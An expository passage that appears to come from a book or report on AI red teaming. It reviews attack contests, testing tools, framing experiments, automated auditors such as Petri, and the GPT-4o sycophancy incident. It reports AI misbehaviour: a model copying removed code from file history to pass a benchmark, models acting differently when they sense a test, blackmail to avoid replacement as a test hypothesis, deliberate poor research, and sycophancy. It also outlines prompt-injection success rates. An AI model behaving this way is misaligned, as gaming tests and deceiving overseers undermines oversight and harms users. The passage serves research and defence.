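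The event therefore produced evidence about ordinary users, even though it was designed for attackers. The evidence is indirect, because everyone there was trying to make the models fail. Researchers would have to study ordinary conversations to learn how often chatbots mislead people who just want an answer.

### Goals that software can check

In HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking contest held in 2023, success nearly always meant making the model print one fixed, harmless phrase. Software could check for the phrase instantly, so the organisers could score a very large number of attempts. Players had good reason to get better at overriding a model's instructions, but no reason to think about who its answers might hurt. A player who noticed that a model gave dangerous medical advice, for example, would have earned nothing for it. The contest can still show which models were easy to override and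 which methods worked.

A later contest set more realistic goals. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes this month-long contest, which the security company Gray Swan organised and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored. Players tried to make AI agents break the rules in 44 simulated situations. In one, the player tried to get an agent with access to medical records to disclose another patient's records. Almost 2,000 players made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Software judged the attempts first, and players could appeal to human experts.

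Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 3.4% and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because players learn from their failures and some models are weaker than others. But a low success rate is still not very reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In the contest, players eventually got every model to break the rules in every way the organisers had asked for.

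Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average when players hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page, compared with 5.7% when they typed them directly into the chat. An agent's safety therefore depends heavily on what it is connected to. But the tools in the contest were simulated, so players could not look for flaws in a real hospital's database or login system. The contest also offered $171,800 in prizes for getting agents to break rules, and no prize for showing that an agent had made a harmful mistake while trying to help an honest user.

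NIST, the US government's standards agency, helped analyse another Gray Swan contest, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. The contests are good evidence that skilled people can get past the defences of many models, but they don't measure how often agents fail when nobody is attacking them.

### Tools and threat models

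Testers' software also affects what they find. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 23 tools for AI red teaming and related testing. Some run a fixed set of prompts and are easy to use, but cover only the threats their developers had in mind. Others let testers build their own evaluations, but require them to write code and supply the prompts. A nurse or social worker who can't program is therefore likely to depend on threat models chosen by programmers.

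More than half of the tools used an AI model to judge the answers, and none had a built-in way for people to score them. The researcher found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. A team can still export the answers and read them, but it has to organise that work itself, so a hurried team will probably use the tool's score.

A threat model does not have to include an attacker. In one CSET example, a chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal training who doesn't know the risks. That person might rely on the advice in court and be fined. A tester working from this threat model would ask ordinary questions and check the answers with a lawyer. The same tester might never do this if the threat model described only criminals trying to steal data.

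The people who write the threat model have to guess what might go wrong. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* points out that companies' predictions about their models' effects determine which testers they recruit and what they ask those testers to test. Testers can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none does not prove that there are none.

### What reviews of the practice found

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also covers 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaks. It divides risks by whether people agree about them. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not reveal private data, for example, but people disagree about what counts as hate speech or whether a model should explain how bombs work. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks, 19 only with agreed ones, and 14 with both. The other two left the risks to be defined from scratch.

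Researchers in this field have worked on more than conventional security, and the review criticises them for spending too much effort on answers that might be acceptable in some contexts. However, it searched for the word "jailbreak", which would tend to bring up papers about getting models to say forbidden things. A paper about hate speech can also be entirely about attackers if it only studies how to force a model to produce such speech.

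In the six exercises in the review, crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two projects with experts lasted six or seven months. Testers in all six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But none of the exercises led a company to withhold its model, and it was often unclear whether the company had fixed the problems. The review covers only exercises with public reports, so companies may have cancelled other models after private tests.

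*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader record of tests by Microsoft's AI red team. In one, an outdated video-processing component gave attackers a possible way to reach internal systems. In another, testers checked whether an image generator gave people stereotyped genders when the prompt did not specify gender. The team learned that simple attacks often work, that testers should consider the whole system and how people will use it, and that harms such as bias are common but hard to measure. It also concluded that automation can widen the search but human judgement remains essential.

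Microsoft chose to publish these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often its testers miss problems, but they show that one team can look for both traditional software flaws and social harms. Critics of AI red teaming disagree about which of the two it neglects more.

### The case for more security

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams have learned too little from cybersecurity red teams. A real attacker will use the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it, so testers who attack only the model are not behaving like one. They may spend weeks looking for a jailbreak when a badly protected database would give them easier access to the same information.

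Security red teams first plan the test by agreeing with the client on rules of engagement, which set out the scope, the threat model, what testers must not do and who will hear about the results. They then scan the system for possible ways in, analyse the weaknesses they find and try to exploit them. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on security red teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning, scanning or analysis stages. They also reported no attacks on conventional software, and the security papers reported none on AI components.

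This comparison shows that the two groups write about different things, but it is weaker evidence of what they do. A university researcher who invents a jailbreak has no client to plan with, and a company's testers may scan its servers without publishing a paper about it. The Gray Swan contest had detailed scenarios and rules, and Microsoft's team did find a flaw in conventional software. The counts also come from an earlier review by several of the same researchers, so they are not an independent check on the argument.

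A case of poor coordination supports the argument better. Researchers found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and told OpenAI, which then made the attack harder. Google later released models with the same weakness. Cybersecurity has established channels for warning every company that might be affected. Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams should use and adapt these channels, although they acknowledge that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix.

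They also acknowledge that security red teams have mainly been concerned with harm to organisations. They list mental health and other social risks among the new problems AI poses, and recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists if a test's goals include such risks. But a client who is worried about stolen data may not think to include them.

### The case for looking beyond the adversary

Gillespie and colleagues are more concerned about who sets those goals. They compare AI red teaming with the early years of social media, when companies had their own engineers and other employees decide what to remove. One early approach was "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced, because few had experienced those harms themselves. AI companies now worry about many of the same kinds of content, and they too began with small internal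 groups working largely in private.

The comparison with social media moderation makes it plausible that AI companies will repeat the mistake, but it doesn't show that an adversarial approach causes it. Social media moderators weren't trying to break anything, and they missed harms because of who they were and what they knew. A company could therefore hire testers who aren't adversarial and still have the same problem. Gillespie and colleagues say their essay does not report a particular empirical study.

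They also describe testers who play harmless users, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. Red teamers can therefore look for harms without pretending to be criminals. But they have to think of that user, and know enough about eating disorders to recognise bad advice.

Friedler and colleagues doubt that better testers would be enough. They argue that red teaming works well when everyone can agree that a test has succeeded, as when a model reveals a credit card number, but badly when the outcome is disputed. For example, a tester may show that a model describes two groups differently, but people will still disagree about whether the difference is unfair. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, they would leave some of the most important questions to other methods, and they recommend combining red teaming with outside audits, public consultation and assessments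 of a system's likely effects on people.

The research literature only partly supports this side. Of the 104 papers, 69 address disputed risks, so it would be unfair to say that researchers ignored social harms. But Friedler and colleagues could reply that researchers can study a harm without consulting the people it affects. For example, a researcher can test a model for insults against disabled people without asking any disabled people which answers would hurt them.

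### Where both sides could be right

Suppose a city uses a chatbot to help people apply for housing benefit. A red team spends a month trying to make it swear and reports that it is very hard to provoke. The team did not notice that anyone could read other people's applications by changing a number in a web address, or that the chatbot gave wrong deadlines to people who wrote in poor English. Sinha and colleagues would expect a security team to find the exposed applications, and Gillespie and colleagues would want someone to talk to the applicants.

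Both failures occurred because the team tested the model in isolation. One side of the debate wants testers to pay more attention to the surrounding software, and the other to the people who use it. Microsoft's examples suggest that a well-funded team could realistically do both.

The two sides disagree more seriously about which problems should come first. Sinha and colleagues would rank vulnerabilities by how much damage they could do and how likely someone is to exploit them. That works for the exposed applications, but the wrong deadlines can hurt people without anyone exploiting them. The city would need to know how often the mistake occurs, who is affected and what they lose. It would also need to weigh a missed rent payment against a breach of privacy.

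Most contests use a security tester's standard, in which a single success proves that a flaw exists. Under this standard, the model ranked as safer can do more harm to the public. In a hypothetical case, an expert can break model A after 50 attempts and model B after 500, but model A gives bad advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations and model B in one of every 100. A contest would rank model B as safer. But if a million honest users each had one conversation, model B would give bad advice to about 10,000 of them and model A to about 100. The contest's ranking is the better guide if the main danger is one determined attacker who could cause a disaster.

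### Does security culture explain the gaps?

Some habits from hacking could make testers overlook ordinary users. Over several decades, the profession came to treat "security" as mostly a matter of technical flaws, and its successful members are used to looking for an intruder. At DEF CON in 2023, the credit card challenge was one of those most like a traditional hacking puzzle. It attracted more than 2,000 submissions, which Friedler and colleagues single out as a sign of intense interest.

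However, players could easily tell when an attempt at that challenge had worked, and with 50 minutes they might have preferred it whatever their background. The event is also good evidence that security people will look for other things. Visitors to a hacker conference spent hours trying to draw out bias and misinformation because the organisers had asked them to. In the Anthropic project, people with no known security background also repeated easy attacks.

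The client's scope explains these results more directly. DEF CON's organisers also changed what players did by changing the task the following year. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), players in 2024 reported flaws in a single model, instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several. A winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that the organisers wanted flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is meant to do. An assignment can also be too vague to help testers, as in *Organization Matters*, where red teamers had to work with varying definitions of harm and too little guidance or research about users.

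The subject changed even more between two exercises run by Singapore's government. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in late 2024. In January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak hidden flags. IMDA, the government agency responsible, says in its *Challenge Report* (2026) that the second group included linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists, but they all looked for flags because that was how they scored points.

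The second exercise differed from the first in its partner and testers as well as its scope. Still, the 2026 report is not evidence that sociologists don't care about bias. The exercise also showed that testers' backgrounds can matter within a narrow scope. Testers did the same seven challenges in English and in a language of their own country, and three of the four groups of methods had higher success rates in the local languages, though one by only a percentage point. Testers who spoke only English could not easily have found these weaknesses.

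Sinha and colleagues complain that testers concentrate on the model and leave the other software alone. Legal risk may explain why outsiders do this. An outsider who types questions into a chatbot is using it roughly as the company intended, but one who scans the company's servers without permission may be breaking the law. Sinha and colleagues also note that leading developers' terms often give researchers acting in good faith no protection. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, when researchers published the attack that extracted training data, OpenAI changed its terms to forbid such attacks. But legal risk cannot easily explain why a company's own testers, who have permission, would ignore its database.

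Governments' interests can also influence what people test. DEF CON's 2023 event had White House support, and its organisers based their categories on a White House document. Their announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, mentions the White House science and technology office's involvement in the headline. This official attention widened the test to include bias and false information. A government more worried about biological weapons could narrow it again, even if the testers' values stayed the same.

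The explanation that exercises test what is easy to measure fits the contests best. Software can recognise a fixed phrase or a flag, and judges can agree on whether a credit card number has leaked. It is much harder to measure whether a chatbot makes a lonely person more isolated over six months. This explanation is incomplete too, since most of the reviewed papers dealt with disputed risks. Researchers often made those risks measurable with software trained to recognise offensive language. They could then count insults easily, but might miss polite answers that did more harm.

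These explanations overlap, because people with a background in security helped create the contests and their scoring rules. Hackers held capture-the-flag contests long before language models existed, and the 2026 Singapore exercise adopted the format. Players in such a contest may overlook ordinary users only because the rules require them to look for something else. But those rules may have seemed natural to the organisers because of their experience with hacking. Security culture could therefore affect the results even if it didn't affect how individual players think.

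### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To compare testers with and without a security background, researchers would need to vary the assignment as well as the testers, while keeping the model, time and pay the same. If all the testers received the same narrow instructions, both groups might report only leaked passwords, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that background made no difference. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

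| Explanation | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Security culture | Testers' backgrounds, with a wide assignment | Security specialists still report fewer harms to ordinary users |
| Client's scope | The assignment, with similar testers | Testers from every background report more of these harms when the assignment includes them |
| Legal risk | Whether outsiders have written permission to test everything | Outsiders with permission examine much more of the surrounding software |
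| Policy attention | Nothing; compare tests before and after a new law or official request | Companies change what they test soon afterwards, with the same staff |
| Ease of measurement | Whether harms that need human judgement earn as much as those software can check | Testers spend more time on harms that need judgement |

More than one prediction could be right. Security specialists might report more social harms when asked for them, but still find fewer than nurses or teachers do. That would suggest that scope causes part of the gap and background the rest. Researchers would also have to choose the judges carefully, because a panel drawn only from security might dismiss the nurses' best reports, and a panel of only nurses might not understand a serious software flaw. Mixed panels that did not know who wrote each report would reduce this problem.

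Such an experiment would test only individual testers' habits. To find out whether security culture affects the people who design the tests, researchers could ask organisers with different backgrounds to plan an exercise for the same product and budget. They could then compare whom each organiser would recruit, what they would award points for and which harms their plan would leave out.

Organisations that keep their old assignments could already use them to answer the smaller question of whether testers ever reported a serious harm outside the scope, and what happened to the report. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* has collected 228 sets of instructions, which could help researchers choose assignments to compare. If security specialists often reported such harms and managers discarded the reports, the managers' priorities would be a better explanation than the testers'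 training. A lack of such reports would be harder to interpret, since people may stop reporting problems they weren't asked to find.

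## Experiments on instructions and automation

Organisers of a red teaming exercise partly decide what it can find when they write its instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026, Michael Feffer and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. They took the idea of a framing effect from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1981 that people may decide differently about the same problem when it is worded differently.

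### What organisers tell testers

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods. People did the testing in 38, and software did it in the other 190. The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including how narrowly they named the harm, whether they gave examples, whether they defined "harmful", and how much time they allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Their length ranged from one line to more than 500 words. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may therefore have little else in common. The review could include only published work, and some researchers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse.

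People and models tend to get opposite kinds of instruction. Organisers set limits for people, such as telling them to document a destructive action without carrying it out. Developers often tell an attacking model that no ethical rules apply, because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse. Organisers often recruit people with particular qualifications, whereas a developer may just tell a model to act as an expert, with little explanation of what that means. If much of an expert's skill is tacit, this instruction can help only when the model has already learned the skill in training.

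### Forty-five versions of one task

Feffer and colleagues experimented with five templates written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each template to ask for harm to people's autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm. The rewrites had three levels of detail: the general kind of harm, a narrower type, or one specific example of that type.

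5 templates × 3 kinds of harm × 3 levels of detail = 45 sets of instructions

45 sets × 100 attacks × 5 target models = 22,500 attacks

One small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote all the attacks and revised them in response to feedback. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply out of ten, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a success. After they removed unusable replies, 20,812 remained.

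| What differed | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length of instructions | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. As the instructions became more specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Attacks on the largest target model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but about 5% of the time when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. A vague instruction may also lead the attacker to ask for milder things, so a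 higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean a more useful test.

The effect of detail is the most trustworthy of the four, although it is also the smallest. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail while keeping the rest of the task the same. They did not vary examples or definitions separately, which came with some of the templates. There were only five templates, regardless of how many attacks the experiment produced, so those with examples may have worked better for some other reason. The result for length depends on the analysis. Long instructions have the highest rate in the table, but short ones did better once the researchers' statistical model allowed for other differences.

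Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If 17% of attacks succeed at first, increases of these sizes would raise the success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. The kind of harm an exercise looks for can therefore affect its success rate nearly as much as the model it tests. The four properties in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in results. Adding the template, the kind of harm and the target model raised this to about 10%, so whether a particular attack works depends mostly on other factors.

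The researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, once as the attacker and once as a target. It was a stronger attacker than the small model and harder to attack than the other targets. The main patterns were the same, however, so they are probably not peculiar to one weak model.

### Would people respond the same way?

All the attackers were models, so nobody yet knows whether these changes in wording affect human testers. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations cannot replace research with people. Language models are sensitive even to formatting that doesn't change a prompt's meaning and that most people would hardly notice. People can also ignore what they are given, as many of Mattei's beginners did with their sheet of commands.

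Examples might help beginners who don't know where to start, but they might also lead experienced testers to try the same thing as everyone else, much as bounty hunters rush to copy the attack in a new report. The effect could well depend on a tester's experience, and telling a model to play an expert can't show whether it does.

Larger changes to an assignment seem to affect people, since players at DEF CON looked for whatever the organisers asked for. *STAR* (2024) used generated instructions to send human testers to different risks, and reports that this directed their efforts at no extra cost. A longer description of the same risk is a smaller change and may not have the same effect. Researchers could test the wording fairly cheaply by randomly assigning crowdworkers to different versions of the same task.

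### What software took over

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to red team another, an approach many researchers have since built on. Perez's team trained the attacking model for the task, so it needed only a single line of instructions. Software had taken over writing the prompts, but the developers still needed some way to teach the attacking model what they were looking for.

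Feffer and colleagues classified the automated methods partly by how they provide guidance about harm. In some methods a person names the harm, while in others, including the one Perez used, the attacking program learns from examples or from another program's scores. Some methods combine the two. The classification has no category for methods without such guidance.

Automated methods also differ in what they keep from one attack to the next, according to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026). The simplest keep successful prompts, and others collect strategies or whole attack programs. The paper's own system keeps explanations of why an agent failed, in a form that later tests can disprove. Recording explanations is more ambitious than saving prompts, because a correct explanation could help a defender fix the cause.

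### People with and without programs

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a website where users try to get flags out of protected language models. The records cover 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the AI security company that built Crucible, so they have a commercial interest in automated testing.

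They counted each user's work on each challenge as one case.

| Approach to a challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Both manual and automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Cases with any automation had a success rate of 69.5%. They did better than manual cases on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall result does not come from a few easy puzzles, though on several challenges hardly anyone used automation.

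However, this compares people who used programs with people who didn't, and those who chose to write one may have been more skilled or more determined. The way the researchers identified automation also favoured it. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used other software to classify the rest. A user who tried three prompts and gave up therefore counted as a manual failure.

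Persistence alone could explain much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. About 2% of attempts across the site succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would include a success about 15% of the time, and 472 almost always would. The challenges varied far too much for this calculation to predict actual results, but it shows that automated sessions can succeed more often without making better attempts.

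Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend that people think of strategies and let software try variations. Their success rates don't establish this advice, because users who combined manual and automated approaches succeeded less often than those who relied on automation. Perhaps people combined them mainly on challenges where they had got stuck. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The researchers warn against concluding much from this difference, since people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve by hand in a minute.

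Other research has found a large advantage for people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of a study in which people and automated methods attacked models with added defences. According to the review, people got past one defence 51.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for several automated methods combined. Against another defence, the figures were 87.9% and 68.3%. These figures are second-hand and compare people with particular automated methods, so they do not contradict the Crucible results.

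*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why human and automated attacks are hard to compare. Many attempts in an open contest come from beginners or from people submitting the same thing repeatedly, so the average understates what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts understates how efficient software is, since it may make thousands more but still finish sooner. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming also has no standard measure of success. A company choosing between people and software would learn more from the cost of each serious finding, including the time someone spends checking the output.

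### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is an AI agent that tests another model, usually through long conversations in which the agent may play a user and invent the results of the model's actions. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an auditing tool. To use Petri, a researcher begins with a hypothesis, such as that a model will use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and describes a scenario that would test it. Anthropic calls this description a seed instruction.

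Petri's auditor model plans the test, writes the messages and simulates any tools the target needs. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. The company says a researcher can test a hypothesis with only minutes of hands-on work.

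Petri has therefore automated much of the work in the middle of a test, but people still supply the scenarios and scoring criteria. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the developers spend most of their time on seeds thinking of possible behaviours and situations. They read about real incidents and safety research and discuss ideas with colleagues. They then test rough versions, read the transcripts and correct the instructions. This sounds a lot like how people learn to find other kinds of flaws, through apprenticeship and trial and error.

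The developers also had to make the scenarios more realistic, because models often noticed that they were in a test and might have behaved better as a result. After the changes, Claude models mentioned being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47%. But some models missed a temptation when it was hidden among ordinary documents, so a model can score well in such a test because it overlooked the chance to misbehave.

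Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to assess whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see it as independent of any AI company. The handover changed who controls the tool, but users still have to choose good scenarios. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an audit that starts from seed instructions and ends with scores on a set of dimensions.

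The auditor's design can greatly change the results. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that works with real coding agents, whose actions take effect in a live environment. On a scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. Giving Petri some of ANCHOR's tasks and instructions and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. ANCHOR's developers ran the comparison, and their auditor was expected to do well because it was built to get results from coding agents. Still, someone using only Petri would have thought the model much safer.

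### Models that write the scenarios

Some researchers have also tried to automate the ideas. *AlphaPetri* describes a system in which models write seed instructions, keep the successful ones and develop new versions of them. In a small pilot, 4 of 15 machine-written seeds got a model to deceive its user, compared with 5 of 15 written by people. With so few seeds, the machine-written ones could easily be better or much worse than this result suggests.

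The system also rewards seeds that bring out rare or undiscovered behaviours. But it chooses these behaviours from the dimensions on which Petri scores a model, so an "undiscovered" behaviour is one that people have already named but the system has not yet found. Models can write varied scenarios for testing deception without evaluating whether deception is the right thing to test.

Other systems similarly leave people to decide what the tests are for, though the systems can be very inventive in how they test a model. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers named each failure and wrote a scoring guide, then told the auditor to invent a new scenario. The attacking model in *CART* (2026) adapts each prompt to earlier results and is instructed to keep its prompts diverse, but it works from a list of risks that someone supplied.

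### A thousand times as many attempts

Suppose a chatbot can cause twelve kinds of harm, and the instructions for testing it name ten. An attacking model aims each attempt at one of the ten, and 2% succeed. A thousand attempts will produce about 20 harmful answers. A million will produce about 20,000, but all of them will be of the same ten kinds.

The attacker might come across the other two by accident. If one attempt in 10,000 produces an answer with a harm that is not on the list, a million attempts will produce about 100 such answers, whereas a thousand will probably produce none. More attempts can therefore find harms outside the list. But if the judge checks only for the ten named harms, it will score all 100 answers as harmless, and people who read only the highest-scoring transcripts will not see them.

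The table shows how many kinds of harm the test could report after a very large number of attempts.

| | Judge knows ten harms | Judge recognises all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker keeps to the list | 10 | 10 |
| Attacker explores beyond the list | 10 | Up to 12 |

Something similar can happen with Petri. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect hidden preferences trained into a model. Petri's standard seeds did not tell the auditor to look for unusual preferences, and none of the judge's 38 dimensions covered them. The researchers expected this setup to miss many of the preferences, so they replaced the seeds and the scoring but kept the auditing machinery unchanged. They could do this because they knew what kind of thing was hidden, which a company testing a new model would not know.

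A developer can also report rising coverage without finding a new kind of harm. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) measures coverage by counting combinations of a risk category and an attack strategy, and this count grew as the system generated more attacks. The measure is useful for checking whether a test was thorough within its scope, but an attacker could try every strategy in every category and still miss a harm that has no category.

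One model can succeed more often than another while varying its attacks less. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared models that repeatedly attacked the same vulnerable software. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of runs and GPT-4o-mini on only 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A company that wants to confirm a known weakness would prefer Gemini Flash-Lite, while one that wants to find as many ways in as possible might prefer GPT-4o-mini.

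*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among programs that attack AI agents. The strongest single attacker found five real attacks, all of one type. Three simpler attackers with different strategies together found only two, but of different types. The numbers are too small to show which arrangement is better, but they do show why a team that rewards only the number of successful attacks may end up with many versions of the same attack.

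### Searching without a list

The example of the twelve harms no longer holds if the attacker can search freely and a person or system can recognise a harm that nobody named. Few tests have been designed to meet both conditions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counted 33 benchmarks for risks that people had anticipated but did not yet understand, and only two for risks that nobody had foreseen.

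Some of the best evidence that automation can work comes from three auditing agents that Anthropic built in 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for concerning behavior. Researchers tested it on models they had trained to have ten different quirks, and it found seven. It also helped bring out something in Claude Opus 4 that few testers would be likely to look for, a "spiritual bliss" state in which the model drifts into spiritual language during long conversations.

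The agent did this by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which people then had to read. It took over much of the searching, but people still did much of the work of recognising real problems. It also missed some of the more dangerous quirks. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents struggled with subtle behaviour, such as deliberately doing poor research, and with behaviour that was hard to trigger. People had planted all ten quirks, so finding seven does not mean the agent would find 70% of the problems in an ordinary model.

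Another agent had to work out the hidden goal of a specially trained model, a task Anthropic had previously given to teams of people. It succeeded in only 13% of runs, and its tendency to fixate on early ideas was part of the reason it failed in the others. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the many runs achieved less than they might have. Either they tended to make the same mistakes, or the system that pooled them failed to pick out the right answer. People fixate too, but a team can include people with different backgrounds, a variety that copies of one model lack. Anthropic has since released 56 models with hidden behaviours to help researchers compare such agents, and says that basic questions about how to build the agents are still open.

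*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool for finding strange behaviour without first asking a judge whether it is bad. The tool summarises each action an AI agent takes, groups similar actions and highlights those that one model takes much more often than other models do. A person then decides whether the highlighted actions matter.

Zhong and colleagues used it to examine Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed. Within ten minutes, they noticed that one model was looking through the files' history unusually often. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. When the organisers deleted the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

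The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a similar action. It called the action routine, but reversed its judgement after they gave it a report describing the cheating. It could understand the problem but did not identify it unprompted. People still had to supply the list of misbehaviours, though the tool had helped them find a new one to add. Describing new kinds of misbehaviour to the judge in this way made some weaker judges more accurate.

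In three tests, the tool led reviewers to a confirmed problem within about 4 actions on average, whereas picking at random took about 6, 29 and 91 actions. All three tests involved cheating on programming tasks, which is easier to recognise than many harms to users. The method also depends on differences between groups, so it could overlook a harm that every model causes equally often.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents software that compares a model's answers before and after a change and describes the differences in words. It proposes hypotheses, such as that the new version contradicts itself more often, and checks them against further answers. People don't have to name the side effects in advance, but they still have to decide which differences are harmful. The method would not reveal a problem that was present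 before the change.

### Knowing when to stop

A developer who searches without a list also needs to know when the search has gone far enough. Statisticians have a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953 for problems such as guessing how many animals belong to species that nobody has yet seen:

estimated chance that the next output shows a new kind of failure = kinds of failure seen exactly once / outputs tested

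Suppose a developer checks 2,000 ordinary conversations and finds five kinds of failure that appeared only once. The estimate is that 5/2,000, or 0.25%, of later conversations will involve a kind of failure that the tests never showed. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations in its first month, that could be about 250 of them.

A developer who recalculates after every test and stops as soon as the figure looks good may have stopped at a lucky moment. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this by calculating an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They applied the method to records of real people using coding agents and got tighter limits than with simpler methods.

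The guarantee has conditions that red teaming rarely meets. The tests must resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, which a million attacks on ten chosen harms would not do. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure and tell whether it is new. Li and colleagues allow a cheap model to do some of this judging, provided that more reliable judges check enough of its work. If those judges miss the same failures as the model, the calculated limit will still be reassuringly low. The limit also measures how often new failures occur, not how much damage they do, and an attacker could search for a failure that ordinary users would almost never meet.

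## Incident reports and what testing had missed

When a model harms someone, we can't tell whether testing missed the problem unless we know what the tests covered. The testers may never have looked for the failure, or their test may have been too weak to show it. They may also have found it and told managers, who released the model anyway. In that case, another test would not help much, and the company needs to change how it makes decisions.

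Hindsight also distorts the record. Testers have many doubts about a new model, most of which prove unfounded, and an investigator who knows the outcome will notice the one that came true. Companies choose which incidents to describe and how much to say. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers look for the causes. Few incidents have a detailed public record so far, and those that do may not be typical.

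### An update that felt slightly off

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, but also fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

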